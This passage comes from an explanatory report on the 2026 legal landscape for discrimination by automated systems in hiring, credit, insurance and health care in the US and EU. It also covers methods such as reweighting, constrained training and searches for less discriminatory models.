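The real disagreement seems to be whether this is discrimination. Each finished model scored everyone by the same rule and never received anyone's race. The office maintains that even a neutral action is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to change the racial balance. Taken literally, this would make it risky for a vendor to choose one of two equally good models because its disparity is smaller. But under the third step, even as the office reads it, an employer that refuses that model gives others reason to infer that it is discriminating.

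### The federal retreat since June 2026

The Uniform Guidelines never had the force of a statute, because Congress didn't give the EEOC power to issue binding rules on what counts as discrimination under Title VII. Courts have often relied on them anyway. The Office of Legal Counsel objects that they make a modest defense very burdensome by listing 34 "essential" items of documentation for a criterion-related study, 19 for a content study and 25 for a construct study. It also objects that they make the employer identify which part of its hiring process caused a disparity, when the statute gives that task to the plaintiff.

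In October, Law360 reported that the EEOC had sent the White House a proposal to rescind "decades-old guidelines" on avoiding inadvertent discrimination in hiring, almost certainly the Uniform Guidelines. According to National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026), the commission has published plans to rescind them, with action projected for November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. The commission doesn't appear to have published a final rule by early December, so the 1978 text is still formally in effect.

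Other agencies have moved faster. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) removed references to the guidelines from its regulations on July 31. The Labor Department rescinded the federal contractor rules that had incorporated the guidelines, effective October 26, HR Daily Advisor reports.

Under the guidelines, employers are for now still supposed to keep records of how applicants of each race and sex fare. On June 24, two weeks after the Justice Department called the guidelines unconstitutional, the White House office that reviews federal paperwork renewed its approval of the recordkeeping requirements through June 2029 (DirectEmployers, 2026). The renewal was probably routine, since the EEOC had started it under the previous administration, but rescinding the guidelines could make it pointless.

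Those records matter more to an auditor than the reports that the EEOC voted 2–1 to abolish on December 8. Since 1966, companies with at least 100 employees and federal contractors with at least 50 have had to state in these reports how many men and women, and how many people of each race, they employ in ten broad job categories (Greene, 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*). The commission argued that the data were unnecessary for enforcement, that the burden outweighed the benefit, and that collecting the data might promote discrimination.

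The reports counted employees, not applicants, so nobody could calculate a selection rate from them. Like the figures in *Wards Cove*, they could raise suspicion but couldn't prove that a particular practice caused a disparity. *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (Hsu, 2026) says the commission used them to look for signs of discrimination. Without them, the commission is less likely to notice an employer whose software screens out one group.

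Carrier Management (2026) reported in August that the proposal left in place a separate federal duty to make and keep records. Some states collect their own data. Jackson Lewis, a law firm, lists pay reports in California and Illinois and a Massachusetts law on workforce demographics.

The commission has also withdrawn advice on how to respond to a disparity. Its 1979 guidelines on affirmative action encouraged employers to act when their own analysis showed an actual or potential adverse impact, and allowed measures that took race or sex into account. Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026) explains that the commission rescinded the guidelines on June 29, and that employers can no longer defend themselves by showing that they relied on them in good faith. An employer that responds to a low ratio by favoring the disadvantaged group therefore no longer has that defense.

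In October the commission also voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on applicants with criminal records (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*). In 1979, the agencies gave a ban on hiring people with arrest records as an example of adverse impact.

### What an executive opinion can't change

In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its regulations under Title VI, which covers programs that receive federal money. It reasoned that Title VI's text prohibits only intentional discrimination and had never mentioned disparate impact. Title VII's text, by contrast, has included disparate impact since 1991, so only Congress can remove it, and only the courts can strike it down or impose a narrower reading on everyone.

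The June opinion binds only the EEOC and is neither a court ruling nor a change in legislation, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that private claims and claims under state law survive. A rejected applicant must still file a charge with the EEOC before suing under Title VII, but can go to court even if the EEOC does nothing.

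The opinion could still influence those cases. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) tells employers to expect the department's arguments in challenges to disparate-impact liability. If the Supreme Court accepted those arguments, private plaintiffs would face the same limits as the EEOC.

The loss of federal enforcement probably matters more for software than for a rule such as a height requirement. An applicant can see a height requirement in a job ad, but she may never learn that a model scored her, and she has no access to other people's results. The commission can demand an employer's records before anyone sues, while private plaintiffs usually get them only after a judge lets the case proceed. The office wants judges to require specific facts about causation before that point.

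### Mobley v. Workday

The best-known private suit over hiring software is against a vendor rather than an employer. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued Workday, whose platform many companies use to receive and sort job applications, in a federal court in California in 2023. He alleged that he had applied for more than 100 jobs through the platform and been rejected every time. He claims discrimination based on race under Title VII, age under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act, and disability under the Americans with Disabilities Act.

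Workday argued that these laws regulate employers and that it wasn't one. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin rejected Mobley's theory that Workday was an employment agency but accepted his theory that it was an agent of its customers. The statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agent, and Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday's customers delegated to it the traditional job of rejecting applicants. The judge contrasted Workday's software with a spreadsheet, which an employer might use to sort candidates by its own criteria but which plays no part in the decision. One of Mobley's rejections had arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied, which suggested that no person had reviewed his application.

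The judge let the disparate impact claims proceed and dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. Because she ruled before any evidence was presented, she had to assume that Mobley's factual allegations were true. A vendor can therefore be liable if its software works as he alleges, but the ruling didn't decide whether Workday's does. Workday denies that its products discriminate.

In May 2025 Judge Lin provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, a group lawsuit that people must opt into. It was open to people aged 40 and over who had applied through Workday since September 2020 and been denied a recommendation. The group could be enormous, since Workday had told the court that employers rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in that period. The judge found that whether Workday's AI recommendations had a disparate impact on older people was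 a central question common to the applicants, but she did not decide whether they had.

To win, the plaintiffs suing Workday may need more than a single ratio pooled across jobs and employers. The pymetrics study found that one vendor's models could treat the same group very differently from one job to another, and Workday's customers also choose their own requirements. New York's published audits cover only race and sex, so they wouldn't help.

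The Justice Department's opinion doesn't directly affect the age claim. In a footnote, the Office of Legal Counsel sets age discrimination aside because the Constitution doesn't restrict age classifications as strictly as racial ones. But an employer can defeat an age claim by showing that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age, which is easier to prove than business necessity.

### State rules in Illinois and California

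Illinois amended its Human Rights Act to cover AI in employment from January 1, 2026. An employer may not use AI in recruitment, hiring, promotion and similar decisions if the effect is to discriminate against a protected group, even unintentionally. The law also forbids using zip codes as a proxy for a protected group. Employers must give notice that they are using AI for these decisions, but the law doesn't require an audit.

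Regulations from California's Civil Rights Council, in force since October 1, 2025, apply the state's existing discrimination law to automated systems that make employment decisions or help people make them. Employers must keep the related data for four years, which gives plaintiffs a better chance of obtaining the records needed to calculate an impact ratio. The definition of an employer's agent can also cover a company that screens applicants for the employer, so Californians have a way to sue vendors that doesn't depend on how federal courts interpret Title VII.

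California doesn't require audits either, but it gives employers a reason to do them. In a discrimination case, a court can consider whether the employer tested for bias, how good and how recent the testing was, what it found, and how the employer responded. An employer that tested carefully and fixed a problem can use this in its defense, but the results can be used against an employer that found a ratio of 0.60 and kept using the model.

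## Rules for credit, insurance, health care and high-risk AI

Lenders, insurers and hospitals have no counterpart to the four-fifths rule. As of December 2026, none of the main US or EU laws on their models sets a minimum impact ratio, and few clearly require anyone to compare outcomes between groups. Legislators and agencies rewrote several of these laws in 2026, mostly in ways that reduced or postponed testing.

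### Credit without the effects test

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 banned lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status. In 1976 Congress added race, color, religion, national origin, age and income from public assistance. From 1977 until July 2026, Regulation B, which implements the act, recognized an "effects test", the credit version of disparate impact. A lender could break the law without intending to discriminate if a practice hurt one group more than another, unless the practice met a legitimate business need that less harmful means couldn't meet as well. The regulation gave the example of a minimum income for an overdraft line of credit, which might exclude more women than men. A lender could probably keep the minimum by showing that income was related to creditworthiness.

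The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) abolished the effects test in a rule published in April, CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026). A neutral criterion now violates the act only if it functions as a proxy for a protected trait and the lender designed or applied it with the intention of helping or hurting people because of that trait. The bureau's argument runs roughly as follows:

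1. In a 2015 housing case, *Inclusive Communities*, the Supreme Court held that a discrimination law covers disparate impact if its text refers to the consequences of actions as well as to motives, and if that reading fits the law's purpose.
2. Title VII contains such language ("otherwise adversely affect"), and so does the Fair Housing Act ("otherwise make unavailable").
3. The credit act only forbids lenders to "discriminate" against applicants "on the basis of" a protected trait.
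4. The Federal Reserve Board, which wrote the effects test into Regulation B, relied solely on reports by congressional committees, and these can't make up for what the text lacks.

Most of the roughly 64,500 public comments opposed the change. Some pointed out that the Senate's 1976 report names *Griggs* as a guide to applying the act. Others relied on *Inclusive Communities* itself, where the Court also found that section 805(a) of the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims, even though it has no language about consequences. The bureau replies that section 805 contains an exemption for property appraisers that would be pointless if the section covered only intentional discrimination, and that the credit act has no such exemption. The distinction is reasonable, but the bureau concedes in a footnote that Congress added the exemption long after writing the section.

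The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organizations sued in May. Two of them, BLDS and SolasAI, sell bias testing to lenders. According to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), the plaintiffs didn't ask the judge to suspend the rule, which took effect on July 21, and the last brief is due on January 12, 2027.

The change matters more for credit cards, car loans and student loans than for mortgages, because the Fair Housing Act still covers disparate impact in mortgage lending. If a car lender's model had produced the gap in the worked example before July, the women who applied could have used that gap to demand a justification. Under the new rule, they would need evidence that the lender meant to disadvantage women, which may not exist if a learning algorithm found the proxy without anyone choosing it.

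Under Regulation B, a lender may use age as a predictive factor only in a statistically sound scoring system, and it must periodically check that the system still predicts risk. This check measures accuracy, so a system can pass it regardless of the gap between demographic groups.

### Limits on asking for race and sex

The car lender might not know that it had approved women less often. The FDIC's *V-7 Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA)* (2024), a manual for federal bank examiners, explains that lenders generally may not ask applicants about race, color, religion, national origin or sex. They may offer a choice of titles such as "Ms." or "Mr.", but answering must be optional.

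Home loans are the main exception. When someone applies for a loan to buy or refinance a main residence, the lender must ask for their ethnicity, race, sex, marital status and age. If the applicant declines to answer, a lender who can see them must record their ethnicity, race and sex, as far as possible, from appearance or surname. Most mortgage lenders also report such data to the government. In 2010, Congress ordered lenders to collect similar data for small-business loans, but a revised CFPB rule doesn't require them to comply until January 1, 2028.

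A lender may also ask about race or sex to run a "self-test" of its compliance. It must tell applicants that answering is optional, that the purpose is to monitor compliance, and that the law forbids discrimination based on their answers. Regulation B keeps the results of some self-tests confidential if the lender corrects the problems it finds. That protection covers newly created evidence, such as reports from people posing as borrowers, but not a statistical analysis of existing loan files. A lender that wants to analyze its files therefore usually infers race from names and addresses, which introduces the errors described earlier.

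Several commenters asked the CFPB to confirm that lenders may keep inferring race, because state laws and the Fair Housing Act still give lenders reasons to look for disparities. The bureau declined because it considered the necessary guidance too detailed for a regulation and has no authority over most of those laws.

The ban on asking applicants their race makes it harder for a prejudiced loan officer to discriminate, but it does much less to prevent disparities from a model that uses proxies for race. It also makes those disparities harder for an auditor to find.

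### A student lender in Massachusetts

States can still act under their own laws. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest Operations agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million to settle allegations about the models it used to approve and price loans. *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2025) lists a failure to test the models for disparate impact among those allegations. The state also alleged that Earnest had trained its models on arbitrary, discretionary human decisions, which is the same weakness as the managers' ratings in the hiring example.

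One variable in Earnest's model was the average rate at which a college's former students default on their loans. If two graduates have the same income and credit history, but one attended a college with a 12% default rate and the other a college with a 3% rate, a model that uses this variable will penalize the first graduate for other students' defaults. The state alleged that the variable penalized Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white applicants. Earnest agreed to stop using it and to drop a rule that automatically rejected some applicants because of their immigration status. The company also has to keep written policies on its use of AI and report regularly to the state.

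Because the parties settled, no court decided whether Earnest's use of the college default rate was justified. Earnest might have argued that the rate helps predict repayment. The state's announcement doesn't include approval rates, so outsiders can't tell the size of the disparity or how large a gap the state would tolerate.

*No AI Law?* (Metrey, 2025) explains that Massachusetts relied on its ban on unfair and deceptive practices as well as on federal fair lending law. The CFPB's new rule weakens the federal part of such a case, but the state could probably bring a similar case today under its own statute.

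### Colorado's unfinished insurance test

Colorado has come closest to requiring a numerical test outside hiring. Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 21-169* (2021) concerns insurers' use of external consumer data, such as credit scores, shopping habits and social media activity. Using such data is unfair discrimination if three things are true:

- The data, or a model built on them, correlate with race, sex, disability or another protected trait.
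- Their use leads to a disproportionately negative outcome for the group.
- That outcome exceeds the "reasonable correlation" to the underlying insurance practice, including losses and costs.

The third condition makes this closer to a calibration test than to demographic parity. If one group's claims cost 10% more, an insurer could defend charging that group 10% higher premiums, but would have trouble defending 30%.

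In 2023 the Colorado Division of Insurance published a draft rule under which life insurers would compare approvals and prices for Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants with those for white applicants. The law doesn't require insurers to ask customers their race, so they would infer it from first name, surname and address. They would adjust for age, sex, tobacco use, and the type and size of policy. An insurer that found a statistically significant gap of at least 5 percentage points in approvals or 5% in price would have to run further tests to look for the variables responsible.

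A limit on the difference in approval rates gives different results from the four-fifths rule. The table assumes that every gap is statistically significant and that the adjustments change nothing.

| Approval rates | Difference | Impact ratio | Colorado's draft | Four-fifths rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% and 88% | 7 points | 0.93 | Investigate | Pass |
| 50% and 40% | 10 points | 0.80 | Investigate | Borderline |
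| 10% and 6% | 4 points | 0.60 | No further test | Fail |

The draft is much stricter than the four-fifths rule for an insurer that approves most applicants, but it would be a poor test for a product that few applicants get.

The draft never became a rule. According to Milliman, an actuarial consultancy, the division has taken up one type of insurance at a time, starting with life insurance. Insurers now have to follow the Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025), which requires a system of policies and controls for determining whether their external data or models lead to racial discrimination. They must correct any discrimination they detect through the division's "quantitative testing requirements", but the division hasn't adopted any such requirements yet. The regulation covers only race, although the statute also protects other groups.

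The rule first applied to life insurers, and the division extended it to car and health insurers in October 2025. According to InsureReinsure's *Colorado Division of Insurance Expands AI Governance and Framework Regulation* (2025), the division has been able to demand evidence of compliance from them since July 1, 2026. But under a bulletin the division reissued in June, insurers' annual reports don't have to describe quantitative testing until it adopts testing rules (ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004* (2026)).

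### Clinical tools that use race, sex or age

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act forbids discrimination in health programs that receive federal money. A rule published in the Federal Register in 2024 applies it to "patient care decision support tools", meaning anything a hospital, clinic or insurer uses to support clinical decisions. This includes paper flowcharts for triage as well as software (Crowell & Moring, *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions*).

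Besides the general ban, the rule requires organizations to make reasonable, ongoing efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one they find. Whether an effort is reasonable depends partly on the organization's size and resources, and on what the developer has told it about the tool. The rule doesn't require a comparison of patients' outcomes or set a threshold.

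The rule can catch tools such as an older formula for estimating kidney function, which multiplied the result by about 1.16 for Black patients and so made their kidneys look healthier. A Black patient whose result would otherwise have been 18 got about 21, just above the level of 20 at which American patients start to build up time on the transplant waiting list. A hospital that listed the inputs to each of its tools would find this formula quickly, because race is one of its inputs.

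The same search would miss the cost-predicting algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, because the algorithm didn't use race. The general ban would still apply, but the hospital would have no specific duty to look for the problem. The search would also flag many harmless tools, since most medical risk scores reasonably include age or sex. Comparing patients with the same score, as Obermeyer's study did, would be a better test than listing inputs.

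The duties to identify tools and reduce risk have applied since May 1, 2025. A federal court has since voided parts of the 2024 rule to the extent that they expanded the definition of sex discrimination to include gender identity. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) confirmed in June that the rule's core protections remain in effect (HHS (2026)).

The American College of Radiology's *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage* called the department's enforcement intentions unclear after a reorganization and the removal of several compliance resources from its website. The administration's opposition to disparate-impact liability also makes a federal case over an unintended racial gap less likely.

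### Colorado's AI Act, repealed before it began

In 2024, Colorado also passed the first broad state law on discrimination by AI, SB 24-205. It covered consequential decisions in employment, lending, housing, insurance, health care and several other fields. The act would have required developers and the organizations using their systems to take reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination", which included unlawful disparate impact. Organizations using high-risk systems would also have had to complete yearly impact assessments, analyzing the risk of discrimination and describing their steps to reduce it.

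The act didn't specify a metric, a sample or a maximum gap, so a company could have met the assessment requirement without calculating a selection rate for each group. But the company would have had to record what it considered, and an investigator could have asked for that record.

The legislature delayed Colorado's 2024 AI act from February to June 2026, and Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on May 14. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* (2026) reports that the new law drops the duty of care and the impact assessments. The remaining requirements are mainly transparency, notice, recordkeeping and human review, according to Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* (2026). Only the state attorney general can enforce the new law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

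The new law takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Colorado's ordinary discrimination laws still apply, and the records the new law requires could help someone bring a case under those laws. But a rejected applicant who gets an explanation of her own result still doesn't learn how other applicants fared.

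Federal pressure contributed to the retreat. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. It singled out Colorado's act, claiming that its ban on algorithmic discrimination might force models to produce false results, and directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. An executive order can't override a state statute, which would take an act of Congress or a court ruling, but Levi and Ghaemmaghami (2026), in *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act*, attribute the repeal to complaints from the federal government and industry. Goodwin (2026), in *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*, cites another influence, the European Union's decision to delay its own AI law.

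### Indirect discrimination in the European Union

The EU's version of disparate impact is called indirect discrimination. It occurs when an apparently neutral rule or practice puts people of one group at a particular disadvantage compared with others, unless the organization can justify it. The justification has three parts:

1. The practice serves a legitimate aim.
2. It is an appropriate way to achieve that aim, meaning that it actually helps.
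3. It is necessary, meaning that no less harmful method would do the job.

In the worked example, the employer's aim of finding capable workers is legitimate. But penalizing career breaks isn't appropriate if managers merely disliked such breaks, and it isn't necessary if a skills test would find capable workers just as well. Once the women present facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove that it didn't discriminate. This puts more of the burden of proof on the employer than the three-step American test does.

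EU law sets no fixed threshold for indirect discrimination. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), the Court of Justice considered a British rule that protected workers against unfair dismissal only after two years in a job. In 1985, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met the requirement, an impact ratio of 0.89. The court thought this gap too small, on its face, to show indirect discrimination. But it added that a smaller gap could count if it persisted over a long period, which the four-fifths rule does not consider.

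Coverage under EU anti-discrimination directives depends on the trait and the setting. The directives forbid racial discrimination at work and in services such as health care and banking, and sex discrimination at work and in most services. They forbid discrimination based on age, disability, religion or sexual orientation only at work. A bank whose model disadvantages older borrowers may therefore break a national law, but not these directives.

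### The AI Act's high-risk duties

The EU's AI Act adds duties that apply before anyone complains. Its list of high-risk uses includes hiring, credit scoring, decisions about public benefits, and risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance. The list doesn't include car insurance, which Colorado regulates.

The provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, must do most of the work. It must examine its training, validation and testing data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, then take appropriate steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. The data must also be sufficiently representative of the people on whom customers will use the system. For most high-risk uses other than biometrics, the provider assesses its own compliance, without an outside auditor. Banks and life and health insurers that use such systems must also assess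 how they could affect people's fundamental rights, including which groups they might harm.

The act doesn't name a fairness metric or a maximum gap between groups. A provider could examine selection rates, error rates or calibration, and these measures can conflict. Technical standards may eventually narrow the choice. A provider that finds its system doesn't comply has to correct, withdraw or disable it. For a large company, the maximum fine for violating the high-risk rules is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher.

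These duties were due to begin on August 2, 2026, but a week earlier the EU put into force a package of amendments, Regulation 2026/1744, that postponed them (Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026)). They now begin on December 2, 2027 for hiring, credit and the other listed uses, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, has until 2028. The amendments delay providers' duty to look for bias, but existing discrimination law still applies in the meantime.

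### European limits on group data

EU privacy law treats racial and ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation as sensitive, and generally forbids companies to process data about them unless a specific exception applies. Sex and age aren't in this category. A European employer could therefore compare the 600 men and 400 women under the ordinary privacy rules, but would need an exception to compare applicants by race.

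The AI Act lets a company use sensitive data to detect and correct bias, but only if other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, wouldn't be enough. The company must restrict access to the data, record why it needed them, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or no longer needs them. It also must not pass them to other parties, which could make it harder to hire an outside auditor.

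The original EU AI Act let only providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as race, to test for bias. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the 2026 amendments extended this legal basis, which helps organizations that use a system built by someone else. People can still decline to state their race, so a European audit can have the same gaps in its data as an American one.

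### What each set of rules measures

| Rules | What they measure | Who does the checking | Numerical limit | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US credit law, since July 2026 | Intentional discrimination, not unequal effects | Regulators and courts | None | A gap alone isn't a violation |
| Colorado insurance law | Racial disparities linked to external consumer data | The insurer | 5 points for approvals or 5% for price, in a draft only | The insurer must correct unfair discrimination |
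| US health care rule (Section 1557) | Whether a clinical tool's inputs include race, sex, age or similar traits | The hospital, clinic or insurer | None | Reasonable efforts to reduce the risk |
| Colorado's new AI law, from January 2027 | Notice, records and human review, not disparities | The state attorney general | None | No duty to reduce a disparity |
| EU discrimination law | Whether a practice puts a group at a particular disadvantage | Courts, on the parties' evidence | None | The organization must justify the practice |
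| EU AI Act, from December 2027 for listed uses | Possible bias in the system's data | Usually the provider | None | The provider must correct the problem and may face a fine |

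## Correcting a model that fails an audit

Few of these laws specify how a company should reduce a disparity it has found. The company can change the training data, the training process or the cutoffs, or choose a different model.

The table applies these corrections to the hiring example. Every row except the last starts from the model that matches the managers' ratings exactly, including the wrongly low ratings they gave the 40 qualified women, apparently for career breaks. The last row starts from the imperfect model, which recommends the same numbers of candidates but makes some mistakes.

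| Correction | Men recommended | Women recommended | Impact ratio | What gets worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 160 | 0.80 | – |
| Re-rate the files and retrain | 300 | 200 | 1.00 | Accuracy against the old ratings |
| Reweight the records | 300 | 160 | 0.80 | Nothing here, but calibration in a less certain model |
| Drop career breaks, cutoff of 0.5 | 300 | 200 | 1.00 | Accuracy against the old ratings |
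| Drop career breaks, cutoff of 0.9, other proxies left in | 300 | 0 | 0.00 | Women's true positive rate |
| Limit the gap to 5 points during training | 288 | 172 | 0.90 | Accuracy and women's precision, by the ratings |
| Set separate cutoffs for men and women | 276 | 184 | 1.00 | Equal treatment of similar applicants |
| Switch to an equally accurate model | 276 | 184 | 1.00 | Equality of true positive rates |

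### Changing the labels or the inputs

Re-rating the files fixes the cause of the problem. But if the company still tests against the old ratings, the corrected model will appear to make 40 mistakes and its accuracy will seem to fall from 100% to 96%, so the company might reject the better model.

Reweighting takes less work because it leaves the labels alone and changes how much each record counts in training. A common method calculates a weight for each combination of sex and rating by dividing the number of people expected if the two were unrelated by the actual number. Since 46% of all applicants have a good rating, 184 of the 400 women should have one, but only 160 do, so each of those 160 records gets a weight of 184/160 = 1.15. Men with good ratings get 0.92, women with poor ratings 0.90, and men with poor ratings 1.08. Both sexes then have a weighted base rate of 46%.

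The weights make no difference to a model that can match every record, because it will match them all anyway. In a model that gives less certain scores and can distinguish men from women, the weights raise a woman's score from 0.45 to 0.51 and lower a man's from 0.53 to 0.49. With a cutoff of 0.5, she now gets the interview instead of him. The scores are no longer calibrated to the original records, in which only 45% of women like her have good ratings.

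If a company drops career breaks from the data, the model can no longer separate the 40 misjudged women from the other 160. As shown earlier, it then recommends all 200 at a cutoff of 0.5, but none at a cutoff of 0.9 if other proxies still reveal sex. A company therefore has to repeat the audit after removing a variable.

Sometimes a company can transform a variable instead of dropping it. *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* (Gillis, Meursault and Ustun, 2024) gives the example of gross income, which can put elderly borrowers at a disadvantage because it doesn't reflect differences in tax rates. A lender can reduce the problem by giving more weight to income that isn't taxed.

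### Constraining training or changing the cutoffs

Ordinary training looks for the model with the fewest errors. Constrained training also penalizes the gap between groups, for example by minimizing

errors + λ × |men's selection rate − women's selection rate|

A larger λ puts more weight on closing the gap. With 460 places, limiting the gap to 5 points means recommending 288 men and 172 women. Judged by the managers' ratings, this causes 24 mistakes, half as many as full parity would.

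The finished model can score everyone by one rule without using sex as an input. But it can only narrow the gap between men and women by raising scores for features that are more common among women, so it may score a man who has those features above a better qualified woman who doesn't.

Separate cutoffs are more direct. The company keeps the scores but raises the cutoff for men slightly and lowers it for women. As described earlier, such a system can reach parity but fails a paired test.

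### Why equally accurate models can treat groups differently

Two models can make the same number of mistakes about different people. The imperfect model recommends 300 men, of whom 240 are qualified, and 160 women, of whom 128 are qualified. Suppose another model recommends 276 men, of whom 224 are qualified, and 184 women, of whom 144 are qualified. Each recommends 460 people, of whom 368 are qualified, so they are equally accurate. The second model has an impact ratio of 1.00 but does worse on equal opportunity, since it recommends 90% of the qualified women and only 75% of the qualified men.

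Different models can often predict the same outcome equally well, which researchers call model multiplicity. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) argues that, because of this, a model with a disparity almost always has an equally accurate alternative with a smaller one. It concludes that the law should require companies to make a reasonable search for such alternatives before using a model, since companies, unlike rejected applicants, have the data.

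Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, calculate when accuracy and parity must conflict. They measure a model's usefulness as its true positive rate minus its false positive rate, if both kinds of error matter equally. Some set of decisions with no gap is at least as useful as the current model's whenever the current model's usefulness is no higher than

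1 − min(n₁/n₊, n₂/n₋) × (difference in base rates)

Here n₁ is the size of the group with the higher base rate, n₂ is the size of the other group, and n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of qualified and unqualified people. For the 1,000 applicants, the limit is 1 − (400/540) × 0.10 = 0.93. The imperfect model scores 0.63, far below the level at which parity would have to lower its score.

The theorem shows only that such decisions exist for someone who already knows who is qualified. A model working from résumés may not be able to reproduce them.

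### How a search runs

A search along the lines that Black and colleagues recommend has five steps:

1. Choose a measure of performance and decide how large a loss is acceptable.
2. Train many candidate models, varying the input variables, the treatment of missing data, the settings or the random seed.
3. Discard the candidates that perform too poorly.
4. Choose the remaining candidate with the smallest gap in selection rates, using data that played no part in training.
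5. Check the winner on another set of data, because the best of many candidates probably owes some of its result to luck.

Laufer and colleagues tested a simple version that trained 100 similar models and kept the one with the smallest gap. On the Adult income data, this reduced the gap on new data by 0.6 to 4.5 percentage points compared with the average candidate. In the hiring example, with 460 places, that would mean recommending 1 to 11 more women. The random forest models also became slightly more useful, while the logistic regression models became slightly less useful. On a German credit dataset of only 1,000 people, the gap didn't shrink significantly.

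The candidate with the smallest gap in the first check often wasn't the best on new data. Among the random forests, it was the best of the 100 only 30% to 37% of the time. A company that searches honestly can therefore reject a model that later turns out to be less discriminatory, so Laufer and colleagues warn against punishing companies for that alone.

A rejected applicant's lawyers have an advantage over the lender because they can design an alternative model after seeing the results. In an extreme case, their model could memorize who repaid in the lender's old data and approve every later applicant. It would be perfectly accurate on the old data and show no disparity among the later applicants, but it would be useless to a lender. Laufer and colleagues conclude that a court has to judge how a proposed model would perform on people whose data wasn't used to design it.

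Gillis and colleagues replace random trial and error with an exhaustive search of linear models, which add up weighted facts about an applicant. Their method looks for the model with the smallest gap between groups in wrongful denials, without raising the overall rate of wrongful denials or wrongful approvals. It can also prove that no better linear model exists for the data.

In one of the 18 tests, on credit data, the gap between people with short credit files and others fell from 13.9% to 3.3% on the data used for the search. The gains held on separate test data in 15 of the 18 cases. The search can still overfit a small dataset. On the German data, which left only about 200 people for the search, the new models wrongly denied almost nobody, which is not a realistic forecast of their performance on new data.

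Companies also worry that the search for a less discriminatory model could go on forever. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) proposes stopping when the expected benefit of training one more model is less than its cost. The method calculates an upper limit on that benefit, which a company could show to a court. In tests on credit and housing data, each new model after about the 60th improved the result by only hundredths of a percent. Those tests repeated the same training procedure, so changing what the model predicts or collecting new variables could still produce a larger gain.

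### What lenders do, and the dispute at Upstart

American lenders have the most experience with such searches. For *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), Black, Bogen and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, vendors and regulators. Most reported a basic method called drop-one analysis, which removes one variable at a time and retrains the model. A few described training thousands of candidate models and choosing the fairest of those that performed within 1–2% of the best.

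Many lenders also keep data on race and sex away from the people who build the models, for fear that using it would count as disparate treatment. One engineer said that after a bad result, the builders "would just be told to change the model", without seeing the analysis. This makes it hard to fix a complex model.

The most contentious question is how much performance a lender should give up. *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) lists three tolerances that lenders use: a loss of one or two percentage points, any result within the original model's margin of error, or any result better than an earlier version of the lender's system. But some modelers described in the interviews rejected any loss. One participant pointed out that lenders may let a model deteriorate by 2.5% or 5% before retraining it, yet refuse a similar loss to reduce a disparity.

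The online lender Upstart agreed to let a monitor, the law firm Relman Colfax, examine its model, and the firm found that the model approved Black applicants less often. The firm then tried different combinations of variables and settings, accepting any alternative whose performance fell within the original model's range of uncertainty. It found what it believed was a viable model with a smaller disparity. Upstart objected that this model's predictions would be unacceptably less accurate and offered its own alternative, but the firm didn't validate Upstart's claims about that alternative.

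The monitor's standard seems reasonable, since a company can't show that a difference within the margin of error is real. But a real loss could also fall within a wide margin. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* offers a formal test that starts from the presumption that no better alternative exists, which would favor the lender when there is little data.

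Interview participants said that regulators' examinations had motivated their searches more than lawsuits had. The interviews took place before the CFPB abolished the effects test, so lenders may now search less.

### Prompts and internal edits for language models

Employers usually can't retrain the language models they use, but they can instruct a model to ignore race and sex. Karvonen and Marks tried four such instructions, ranging from a short legal reminder to a detailed statement of fair hiring principles. All four worked with simple prompts but not with prompts that included realistic details about the employer. For some combinations of model, details and instruction, the gap between groups reached 15 percentage points.

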